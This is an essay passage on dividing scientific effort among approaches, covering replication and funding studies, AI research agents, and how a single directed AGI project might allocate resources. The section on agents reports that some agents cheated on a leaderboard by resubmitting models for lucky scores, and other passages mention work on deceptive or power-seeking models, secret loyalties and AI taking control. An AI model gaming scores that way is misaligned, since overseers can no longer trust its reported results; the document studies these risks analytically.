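Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably fail more often than this, so a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should choose repeat projects. If they are right, ordinary credit leaves too little reward for long shots, as it does for the weaker long shots in Kitcher's model. But they could not check the failure rates, because failed projects usually don't produce a paper.

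The missing failures also make it hard to say how much risk scientists take. If new projects and jumps were only half as likely as repeat projects to produce a paper, they would make up about 25 percent of what scientists attempt, compared with 14 percent of what they publish. (This treats each link as a separate project, which is a simplification.)

Some scientists take risks anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they do so in the hope of exceptional recognition. They examined about 241,000 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. These articles contained more jumps, and more new links within a field, than typical ones. This fits Kitcher's idea that the desire for a prize draws people to neglected approaches. It doesn't show that the risk is worth taking, because the sample leaves out scientists who took risks and won no prize. Foster and colleagues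 note that the winners may have taken more risks, had better foresight, or been luckier.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further scientists and inventors moved from their own earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This is compatible with the higher citations for new links, because a scientist can report something new to her field while staying close to what she knows. The finding also supports Viola's view that scientists cannot switch methods without loss and that a community should divide them among methods during training.

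### Whether concentrated communities get reliable results

Kitcher's return functions depend on how many people work on an approach, but not on whether they work independently. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether independence matters. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene, and compared them with results from LINCS L1000, a large program of automated experiments. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

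Overall, 55.6 percent of the claims replicated, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The rate is low partly because many effects vary with cell type, dose and experiment length. Among effects that held up across these conditions, claims from a single paper replicated 19 percent more often than chance, and claims with the strongest support in the literature replicated 45.5 percent more often.

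Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims about effects that held up across conditions, each supported by several papers. For each claim, they measured how unequally its authors had contributed to the papers about it. A claim has a *centralized* community if a few people keep appearing as authors, and a decentralized one if the papers come from many separate teams.

Claims from the most centralized communities had 0.36 times the odds of replicating compared with claims from the least centralized. For example, if a claim from the least centralized community had a 75 percent chance of replicating, one from the most centralized would have a 52 percent chance. Claims also replicated more often when the papers supporting them used different methods. A widely supported claim from a centralized community was about as reliable as a claim from a single paper.

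Two papers on the same claim also reported the same direction of effect more often if they had an author in common (98.9 percent of the time) than if they did not (88.9 percent). Some of that extra agreement may arise because collaborators use the same methods and repeat the same mistakes. In that case, ten papers from one group of collaborators are much weaker evidence than ten papers from separate groups.

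This study is observational, so centralization may not be the cause of the lower replication rate. Independent laboratories may prefer to follow up strong, easily reproduced effects, which would replicate more often whoever studied them. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this objection by adjusting for how much each effect varied across experimental conditions. The automated experiments also contain errors, but these should not depend on who wrote the earlier papers.

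The 2018 preprint had a broader title, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*. The word "centralized" can mislead, because it describes who wrote the papers, not who allocated the money. A single funder could pay for ten independent teams, and ten funders could all support the same group of collaborators. The findings are a reason for a director to keep teams separate, but they are weaker evidence against having a director.

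Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested the effect of communication more directly in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems, and varied how efficiently information could travel within each group. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions.

A likely explanation is that slower communication gives people time to develop different ideas before they all adopt the best one so far. Thoma's simulated communities likewise progressed more slowly when everyone could see the whole map. This does not contradict the case for publishing failures, because news of a failure sends people away from an unsuccessful experiment, whereas news of a success may draw them all to the same place.

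### When a leading scientist dies

Prominent scientists may also discourage outsiders from entering their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to fields in the life sciences when an eminent researcher dies early.

After a researcher's early death, their collaborators published less in the field, and scientists who had never worked with them published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The timing of an early death usually has little to do with how promising a field is, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of authorship patterns.

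Kitcher thought powerful laboratory heads could help a community by moving whole groups to a neglected approach. The deaths suggest that such people can also keep newcomers out. But citations measure attention, so the study doesn't establish whether the field learned more than it would have if the leading scientist had lived. The newcomers may also have left other fields where they were needed.

### Funding that tolerates failure

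The best evidence on funding comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011). *Incentives and Creativity* compared life scientists who had long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who had grants from the National Institutes of Health. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, deliverables set in advance, and renewal rules that penalized failure.

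The Hughes group had 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, according to a post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), and the study followed them through 2006. These scientists were already successful, so comparing them directly with other grant holders would be unfair. The study therefore gave more weight to comparison scientists whose records resembled those of the Hughes group. It also compared how each group changed over time. If both groups began with two important papers a year, and the Hughes group rose to four while the other rose to three, the estimated effect would be one paper a year.

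Azoulay and colleagues found that the Hughes scientists later produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. The Hughes scientists' research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new subjects.

We would expect this result if short grants discourage exploration. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky line of research, a scientist with four years avoids the risky one. With a fifth year, her expected gain rises to 1.6, above her expected loss of 1.4, so she has reason to try it. The result also fits the simulations by Sulik and colleagues, in which diverse communities did better only if scientists tolerated failure.

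One main limitation of the study is that Hughes chose its scientists carefully and may have noticed promise that their earlier records did not show. Another is that an appointment could help in other ways, such as through prestige, and the comparison cannot fully separate these from the tolerance for failure. Even if the funding terms caused the whole effect, it might be smaller for scientists less accomplished than these 73.

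The comparison doesn't show that several funders are better than one. A single funder could offer the same long-term support if it let scientists choose their own projects and did not end their funding after the first failure. The comparison also doesn't show how a community should divide itself among approaches. More scientists explored, but the study did not determine how many people worked on each approach or how many the field needed.

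### Building a landscape from citation data

In *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019), Harnagel argues that most simulations of science show only how a community could behave. A "mid-level" model starts with such a simulation and calibrates it with information about real science. As an example, Harnagel models how a funder allocates grants on an epistemic landscape based on citation data rather than hills the modeler invented.

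This is an improvement on choosing two smooth hills for convenience, since studies by Pöyhönen and by Alexander and colleagues found that the best way to search depends heavily on the terrain. But citations are an unreliable measure of an approach's significance. If every researcher cites the same share of the good papers in her field, a paper in a field of 100 people will get ten times as many citations as an equally good one in a field of ten. An approach with many researchers will then look more significant partly because of their number.

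Citation data also cannot measure the height of an approach that nobody has tried. A landscape built from citations might be a good guide to how real funders choose among familiar projects, but it is much less useful for deciding whether scientists have neglected a better approach.

### Measuring a return function

The data support several of the models' assumptions. Scientists tend to gather around familiar subjects, and the terms of their funding seem to affect how much they explore. Independent teams also seem to add more than the same number of overlapping teams, a difference Kitcher leaves out by counting only how many scientists work on each approach. His assumption that scientists can change approaches freely looks wrong. None of these studies tests whether a real community does better with different types of scientist than with uniformly moderate ones.

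These studies record what scientists published, how often others cited it, or whether it replicated. None of them measures how an approach's chance of success changes as people join it, which is the return function that Kitcher's best allocation depends on.

Measuring a return function would require records of many similar problems, including those nobody solved. If approaches with 10 researchers succeeded 20 percent of the time and those with 40 succeeded 43 percent of the time, Kitcher's exponential function would fit these figures with a ceiling of 0.5 and a k of 0.05, the values for the favored approach in the earlier examples.

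But his S-shaped function fits them equally well, with a ceiling of 0.43 that an approach reaches at about 21 researchers. The two functions differ most for very small groups. A lone researcher would have a 2.4 percent chance of success under the first and 0.3 percent under the second. Telling the functions apart would therefore require data on approaches with only one or two researchers.

Missing failures would distort the estimates too. If half of the failures in this example left no record, the success rates would appear to be 33 and 60 percent. The exponential function would then give a ceiling of 0.64 instead of 0.5, and a k of 0.07 instead of 0.05. Foster and colleagues suggest adding research proposals to the data, which would reveal some projects that never led to a paper. Clinical trials may also be useful where sponsors have to register them in advance.

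The hardest problem is that scientists choose their approaches. If they are good at recognizing promising ones, popular approaches will succeed more often even if the extra researchers contribute nothing. Measuring what those researchers add requires cases where the number working on an approach changed for reasons unrelated to its promise. The early death of a leading scientist is one such case, though it also changes who works in the field.

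Grant lotteries could provide better data. A funder that chooses at random among acceptable proposals will sometimes give an approach five grants and sometimes only two. If the funder recorded every approach its applicants proposed and followed the results for long enough, it could compare how the approaches fared. The comparison would require many approaches and a shared standard of success, and it might take decades because breakthroughs are rare.

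*Exploit or Explore?* studies how laboratories divide their resources between projects that look most productive now and projects that would teach them more about where to work next. There is an extensive theory of this choice, but little research on how people actually make it. Laboratories' records of their unsuccessful attempts could show how quickly returns fall within a familiar kind of project, but the most an entirely new approach could achieve would still be a guess.

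## Whether AI tools and AI research agents narrow the range of approaches

Kitcher's return function counts each added researcher as one more independent worker. AI could make that count misleading. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write, reason and produce computer code. Copies with the same training may all rank the same approach as the most promising, in which case adding copies enlarges the workforce without widening the spread of approaches.

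The usual example, in which 100 prize-seekers have a 0.727 chance of finding an answer, shows that such growth might help very little. If 900 copies of a model, each as productive as a person, all join the favored approach, the chance rises only to 0.745. Putting ten copies on the less promising approach instead would raise it slightly more, to 0.748.

Copies of an AI model may also make the same mistakes. If their errors in judging an approach have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 judgments is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and adding more copies hardly improves it. The overlapping teams that Danchev and colleagues studied may have had a similar weakness.

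However, identical researchers don't have to make identical choices, as Kitcher's prize-seeking scientists show. Copies of an AI model could also spread out if each had information about which approaches the others were working on and chose the one where it would add most. They crowd together if they lack this information, or if they use it to choose the approach that is ahead.

### AI tools and the topics scientists study

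Most scientists who use AI use it as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *Nature*) examines what these scientists study, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

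Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They compared the size of the regions covered by samples of AI papers and other papers. The region was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers overall, and smaller in each of the six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers gather around popular results without building on each other's work.

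The crowding seems to occur where data are abundant. Scientists used AI more on topics with more data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. As in Kitcher's competition for credit, scientists may gain by moving to a crowded topic even when the field would gain more if they went elsewhere.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers. They describe this as a contraction of science's focus, which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, so science as a whole may be as broad as before. AI papers also describe similar methods, which could place them closer together in the measurement even if their scientific questions are just as varied. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data cover older kinds of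 machine learning, but their preliminary results for the period since 2023, when language models spread, are similar.

### How much language models repeat themselves

A model used to generate research ideas could narrow a field more directly, by giving everyone the same ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and review others without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, but slightly less feasible.

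Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Once reviewers saw the results, they no longer rated the model's ideas above the human ones, and on many measures they rated the human ideas higher. Both studies used models that are now old. Their ratings also don't measure the spread of approaches, because a model that proposed one new idea a thousand times could score well for novelty while adding only one approach.

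In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI models repeat themselves. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but in 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8.

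Different models also produced similar text, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. If this holds for research, a laboratory that uses models from five companies may get much less variety than it expects.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the repetition. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues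 leave open whether the problem is real.

They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river, but there were also 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Many of the rare ones came from answers that listed several metaphors. The answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 subjects they tried, and rewording the request made the answers more varied.

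Metaphors are only a rough guide to research, but a model's rare answers matter for long-shot approaches. If a model proposes the favored approach 999 times in 1,000, 30,000 runs should still produce about 30 other proposals. Someone has to notice and pursue these, since a majority vote among the runs would discard them all. If the model never proposes a certain approach, more runs won't produce it.

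### Agents at work in AI companies

AI companies now use models as researchers as well as tools. An *agent* is a model set up to carry out a long task, for instance by writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

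Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. No part of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the 26 percent figure on its own internal records, such as Slack messages.

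OpenAI likewise reports that it ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown. These figures show that the companies are doing more research with AI, but not how many approaches they are pursuing. Thirty thousand agents could be working on thousands of different ideas or on small variations of one.

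### Giving agents different starting points

Two experiments tested whether agents do better when they start in different directions, and got opposite results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked teams of nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days on the problem.

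Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's inner workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents in the other team chose their own directions. Both teams shared their findings on a forum.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of AI agents with different research directions reached a score of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. A team without different directions soon concentrated on a few ideas and made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference.

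In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran more teams and found no such benefit. Their agents looked for ways to correct ten common faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the other four agents on its team. A leaderboard ranked every method.

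The agents mostly settled on whatever method dominated the published research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used one general technique, training a model to prefer some answers to others.

Chen and colleagues tested different starting points on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for the whole team, and seven received five ideas, one for each agent. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into eight families of methods and measured their spread by Shannon entropy:

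H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of recent proposals in family i. The result is in bits, and 2^H is the number of equally common families that would give the same spread. If all eight were equally common, H would be 3.

Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits (equivalent to about 3.7 families), while teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits (2.8 families). The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families). Their scores were also similar, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

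This is better evidence than a comparison of two teams, but it doesn't show that spreading agents out is useless, because the agents didn't stay spread out. Their instructions let them abandon the human idea after a fair trial, and they could see on the leaderboard which method was ahead. They behaved much like the followers in the landscape models. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the starting directions kept the agents working on different ideas, and that team did better.

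Concentration may also have been sensible in the jailbreak experiment. The agents could learn within about an hour that an alternative was worse, and they sometimes changed methods when another began to score higher. Doctors in 1980 could not compare the acid and bacterial theories of ulcers that quickly. A lasting spread of approaches is probably more valuable when results arrive slowly, and neither experiment tested that.

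Keeping agents from seeing one another's work might preserve the spread of approaches but worsen their results. In a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran only once, a team working on sycophancy achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement without the shared forum and 23.3 percent with it.

They also tried a rule that let agents test only ideas that another model judged surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Both of these methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the tests the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy was less safe. A simple rule can move agents away from their default ideas, but two cases are too few to tell whether this usually helps.

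### Researchers with no career to protect

AI research agents could plausibly widen the range of approaches. Unlike a human scientist, an agent has no career to protect and doesn't need months of retraining, so it can start on an unpopular method as soon as someone assigns it. It can also repeat another agent's experiment without needing credit as an incentive, which might help with replications that scientists competing for credit neglect.

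Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing power for training. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising by trying very many of them.

For example, a director could assign 34 AI agents to the long shot with a ceiling of 0.1, which none of Kitcher's 100 prize-seekers would join. If each agent were as productive as a person, the chance of an answer would rise from 0.497 to 0.578. Assigning the same agents to the favored approach would raise it by only 0.003.

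But someone has to give the agents that instruction and make sure they follow it. Without it, most of the agents in these experiments followed the published research or the leaderboard. A score can also distort their work much as credit distorts a scientist's. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. Such cheating was rare, but it shows that wasteful competition can arise even among competitors without ambition.

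Even if agents cost little per hour, their experiments can still be expensive. OpenAI notes that computing power limits its progress and may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. If testing an approach that is unlikely to work requires a large training run, it competes with the favored approach for the same machines.

The experiments also gave agents an automatic score to improve, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research. A new approach often has no such score at first. Du Toit had none for his work on continental drift, and an agent assigned to a comparable theory today would need someone to judge its progress.

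## What the models imply for a single directed AGI project

If one project replaced the companies that now compete to build AGI, its director would decide which approaches get researchers, agents and computing power. People who have drawn up plans for such a project have written a lot about safety, security and political control, but much less about how the director should divide the work.

### Proposals for a single project

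*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would allow advanced AI research in only one institution. Member countries would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), would also make the consortium the world's unified project for AGI safety.

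The plan directs the consortium's researchers to look for designs whose limits they can understand in advance. Developers now train very large "black-box" networks and find out afterward what they can do. The researchers would first try to build a provably safe system as capable as existing ones, and only then slowly add capability. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

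Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably speed up safety research. As an alternative to a single facility, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they expect this to complicate security and control.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider a merger of Western AGI developers, without proposing a research direction. They expect pooled computing power to speed up a merged project, and bureaucracy and reduced innovation to slow it down, but they can't tell which effect would be larger. They call the overall merits very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one project.

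The philosopher William MacAskill is more favorable, though also tentative. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he shared as work in progress and does not plan to pursue, describes a project led by the United States and other democracies. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He lists reduced innovation among its disadvantages.

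Under MacAskill's draft treaty, choosing the company is a major decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Dividing computing power among approaches is not listed as one, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could decide it alone. But the choice of company may already determine much of this division, because each company's staff specialize in certain methods.

MacAskill models the AGI project on Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, before becoming a private company in 2001. Outsiders could therefore develop alternatives to its technology. Members of the AGI project, however, would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere,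 so an alternative that required a lot of computing power would need support inside the project.

### Where the plans stood at the end of 2026

No government appears to have started a single directed AGI project by early December 2026. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force that autumn, but its task is to advise. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

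The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was still in committee in November, would regulate developers rather than merge them. It would make superintelligence illegal and require companies to get government authorization to develop certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, but it was unclear what form their AI policy would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

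AI developers pool some resources for other purposes. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a US government program that applies AI to science, according to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The companies are still competing to build the models.

Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for nationalizing the AI companies, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against it. Public ownership would not require a single director, though, because a government could own four laboratories and let them compete.

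International plans have not gone as far as a joint project either. Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI in November, but they announced no major breakthrough and their rivalry over chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Two other proposals involve bodies that would supervise AI developers without replacing them. Around 400 scientists have asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and possibly an oversight body.

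### One project or four rivals

An example with invented numbers shows what a merger might gain or lose. Two approaches to AGI have ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4, and at most one of them can succeed. Each reaches its ceiling with 70 units of resources, and there are 140 units in all. A unit is a certain amount of computing power together with the people and agents who use it.

A project that gives each approach 70 units has a 0.90 chance of success. If its director puts all the units into the favored approach, the chance is 0.50, and the last 70 units add nothing.

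Suppose that four rival companies have 35 units each and share nothing. Each has half of what an approach needs, so it has half the full chance of success if its approach is the right one. (Kitcher's S-shaped curve also gives half the ceiling here.) If two companies work on the right approach and succeed or fail independently, there is a 0.75 chance that at least one succeeds. With two companies on each approach, the overall chance of at least one success is therefore 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.675. If all four choose the favored approach, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 0.47.

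The project is much more likely to succeed than the rivals if its director funds both approaches, but less likely than rivals who split evenly if she funds only one. If she funds both with probability d, the project's chance of success is 0.5 + 0.4d, which exceeds the evenly split rivals' 0.675 when d is more than about 0.44.

Four companies that wanted the prize and knew the odds would split evenly between the two approaches. If three were on the favored approach, each would have a 14.6 percent chance of being first, and any one of them could raise its chance to 15.0 percent by switching to the long shot. Once they were evenly split, no company would gain by switching. But if they all thought the long shot's ceiling was below about 0.23, all four would stay on the favored approach.

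A fair comparison should also assume that the director and the companies have equally good judgment. If the director recognizes the long shot's merit only one time in five, like the evaluators in the earlier example, the project's chance of success is 0.58. If each of the four companies independently has a one in five chance of choosing the long shot, their combined chance is 0.57, so their independence almost fully offsets the loss from duplicated work. If they all follow the same judgment, for example because they read the same papers and hire from one another, their chance falls to 0.45.

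Much of the rivals' disadvantage comes from secrecy. If sharing everything they learned made the two companies on each approach as effective as one team with 70 units, an even split would give the full 0.90 without a director. Antitrust law might prevent companies from cooperating this closely. Townhall mentions that developers have petitioned for an exemption in order to operate safely.

### How much an approach needs before it shows promise

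The 70 units in the example are a guess, and the comparison depends heavily on that number. The table varies only that number and uses Kitcher's S-shaped curve.

| Units an approach needs to reach its ceiling | Project funds both equally | Project funds only the favored approach | Rivals split evenly | Rivals all choose the favored approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
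| 70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.47 |
| 140 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

If 35 units are enough for a full trial of an approach, each company can run one alone, and a merger gains nothing. If a full trial needs all 140, the rivals are too small to make much progress on any approach. A single project then has about twice their chance of success, and it should concentrate on the favored approach.

The cost of training AI models could push AGI toward the bottom row. MacAskill writes that on present trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that rising costs favor fewer projects, not necessarily one. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

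A director who believed the bottom row would put everything on the favored approach. If 70 units were enough, this mistake would lower the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.50. The opposite mistake, dividing the resources when an approach needs all of them, would lower it only from 0.50 to 0.45. A director who is unsure which of these two rows is right should therefore divide the resources unless she is almost 90 percent certain that an approach needs all of them.

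Approaches may also differ in how much computation they need. Both treaty proposals limit computation outside the project, so outsiders could still develop an approach that shows promise with little computation. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times higher than the 10²⁴ that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower their limit as algorithms improve, because smaller training runs could then produce dangerous systems. That makes sense for enforcement, but it would leave outsiders fewer approaches to explore.

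### Disagreement over language models

The example assumes agreement on each approach's ceiling, but AI researchers disagree about whether larger language models can lead to AGI or a different kind of system is needed. One camp might give language models a ceiling of 0.8 and the alternative 0.1, while another might give them 0.2 and 0.6. The averages, 0.5 and 0.35, are close to the numbers above, but a director might well belong to one of the camps and use its estimates instead.

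Even a director from the first camp should fund the alternative if she accepts that 70 units are enough for language models, because the other 70 would add nothing there. But people who are very confident in language models may also expect them to keep benefiting from more computing power. If the director thinks they need all 140 units, she will expect an even split to lower the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.45. Her confidence in language models and her belief that they can use all 140 units reinforce each other.

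Rival companies with different beliefs would spread out across research approaches without anyone planning it, as some of Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists did. The companies can keep disagreeing because they have different owners. In a single project, people who disagree with the director depend on her for their budgets and jobs, so the project would need to protect their disagreement.

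Hausenloy and colleagues would instead restrict the black-box method from the start, which could give safer designs far more support than they get now. They admit there is little empirical evidence for such designs so far, so their proposed consortium would also need a way to find out whether its favored approach had failed.

### Failures that approaches share

As in the earlier example with 100 researchers, funding both approaches helps less if both could succeed. The project's chance of success would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 if the outcomes were independent, and to 0.50 if the long shot could work only when the favored approach did.

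Real approaches to AGI probably share several possible causes of failure. Two companies may build separate models with similar networks, training data and chips. If that kind of network cannot produce AGI, both will fail. Research agents can add another shared weakness if they are all copies of one model. A long shot that uses a different kind of network may therefore be worth more than a close variant of the favored approach, even if the long shot has a lower ceiling.

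A merger also means that one badly run organization can ruin every approach it funds. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that bureaucracy or political interference paralyzes the project. A director who funds both approaches, and would otherwise have a 0.90 chance of success, then has a 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 chance, the same as four rivals who split evenly and run their companies well. The drawbacks MacAskill lists include bureaucracy that makes the project fall behind competitors and incompetence that leads to AI taking control from people.

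The same tradeoff applies to security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could spend more on each, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it might also attract earlier and more serious attacks. If thieves broke into one of four companies, the other three might keep their secrets.

### Safety methods that look right

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who can recognize the right structure, the members of an AGI project may not agree that they have built AGI, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that decision to an expert committee if necessary. Recognizing a safe system is harder still. A system that behaves well in every test may behave badly after release, so adding researchers to a safety method may produce more convincing evidence that the method works without making it more likely to work.

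Independent checking helps catch flawed safety methods. A flawed method with a 20 percent chance of passing one team's review has a 4 percent chance of passing two if the teams' errors are independent, but still a 20 percent chance if the second team uses the same tests and makes the same mistakes. Danchev and colleagues found that biomedical claims held up more often when many separate teams had studied them, which is some reason to expect the same in AI.

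Rival companies have the skill and the motive to find faults in one another's systems. A company can win customers by showing that a competitor's product is unsafe, whereas a scientist who competes for credit has little reason to repeat a colleague's work. Davidson and Hadshar count the loss of this scrutiny among the disadvantages of merging AGI projects into one. They also worry that a single project could more easily build AI with secret loyalties to particular people, because fewer outside experts would be able to detect those loyalties.

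However, independent developers can make independent mistakes. Suppose each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project that judges equally well.

So independence helps when one success is enough, as in the search for an approach, and hurts when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Under the earlier inequality for choosing between theories, the risk of a very harmful mistake is a reason to divide the work only if dividing it makes the mistake less likely. With four developers who can each release a system, dividing the work may make it more likely.

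### When the goal is caution

This section has so far treated building AGI as the goal. But the optimal spread of approaches depends on the goal, and both proposals for an international project put control ahead of speed. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly largely so that developers can slow down at dangerous points, even if only for a few months at a time.

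Suppose again that the favored approach has a 0.5 chance of producing AGI and the long shot has a 0.4 chance. This time, suppose also that AGI from the favored approach would have a 0.6 chance of being safe, and AGI from the long shot a 0.9 chance.

| Approach | Chance of safe AGI | Chance of unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Favored approach | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Long shot | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Suppose the harm from unsafe AGI is H times the benefit of safe AGI. Fully funding the favored approach then has an expected value of 0.30 − 0.20H, and fully funding the long shot has an expected value of 0.36 − 0.04H. If H is between 1.5 and 9, the director should fund only the long shot, even if that leaves half of her resources unused. If H is more than 9, she should fund neither. In Kitcher's models, an extra researcher can be useless but does not make the community worse off in this way.

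Competing companies would find it very hard to follow this advice. A company that gave up the favored approach would leave it to the others, who might build the unsafe system anyway. Hausenloy and colleagues say that the safer designs they describe cannot compete with black-box systems with more computing power. This is a good argument for exclusivity, since only an authority over every developer can end a line of work throughout the field.

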